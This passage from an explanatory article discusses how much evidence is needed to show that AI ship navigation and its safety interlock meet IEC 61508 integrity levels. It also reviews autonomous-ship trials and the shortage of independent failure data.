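One failure in 100,000 hours is a modest target. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this rate is the upper limit of the lowest level for functions that must act often or continuously.

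| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free operation needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 ship-years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 ship-years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 ship-years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 ship-years |

Sea trials cannot run long enough to demonstrate the higher levels. The standard therefore relies on calculation for hardware, where component failure rates are known, and on strict development and checking methods for software. Confidence in the interlock must come from proof and exhaustive testing rather than operating hours, which is another reason to keep it small.

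A new version of the interlock arguably resets the count of demands to zero. A new version of the AI leaves the interlock unchanged but alters the proposals that the interlock has to check, so 300 demands from a cautious AI are weak evidence of how the interlock would perform with a bolder one.

### What ships in service have shown

The public record of AI navigation is limited compared with a standard of 300,000 hours. Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation supports, includes some of the broadest trials. ClassNK describes five groups that tested a tourist boat, coastal container ships and large ferries on commercial routes. The ships sailed automatically from berth to berth and avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats, while seafarers on board supervised.

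That is useful evidence that the technology can work in real traffic. But ClassNK's summary doesn't include hours or the number of human interventions, and a supervised voyage can look flawless because somebody took over at the right moment. In 2023, ClassNK described autonomous navigation as having no track record and warned that "you won't know until you use it". It proposed a database of defects and near misses, so that problems on one ship could lead to changes on others. At the time, the programme's partners were aiming for regular service in 2025.

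Yara Birkeland, a battery-powered container ship in Norway, is the best-known ship in the field. It entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board. Assessing its automatic navigation would require a log of the hours under automatic control and every time the crew intervened, because the cargo carried and diesel saved on crewed voyages are evidence only about the ship and its batteries.

The bulk carrier owner Polaris Shipping is at an earlier stage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes a study launched in June 2026 on leaving the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier unattended in quiet parts of the ocean. Polaris will use the ship's operating data and crew response times to decide when people must be on the bridge. Avikus, part of the shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, is responsible for the technical requirements, and ABS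 will evaluate safety. The announcement contains plans and company statements but no results. DNV, an outside body, has checked Avikus's existing support system against set requirements and given it type approval, but this approval does not provide a failure rate at sea.

For large ships with AI navigation, most claims still come from those who build, own or certify them. Most of the independent evidence comes from detailed accident investigations of conventional ships, and from published simulations and small-boat trials that report their failures. The Manawanui inquiry was less independent because the Defence Force ran it, although an outside King's Counsel reviewed it.

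Engineers are still discussing what evidence would show that a ship's fallback behaviour is safe. In the October 2026 article *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot of IMarEST, the marine engineers' institute, treats this as an open question and warns that each operator, supplier and regulator may develop a separate way of answering it. Kei also notes that autonomous navigation lacks a common benchmark.

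IMO's experience-building phase could help, but DNV reports that IMO can adopt the mandatory MASS Code without completing that phase. Pooling data from several ships would build up operating hours much faster. Ten ships that each spend 5,000 hours a year under AI control would reach 300,000 hours in six years, provided they all run the same version of the interlock and their owners report every failure.
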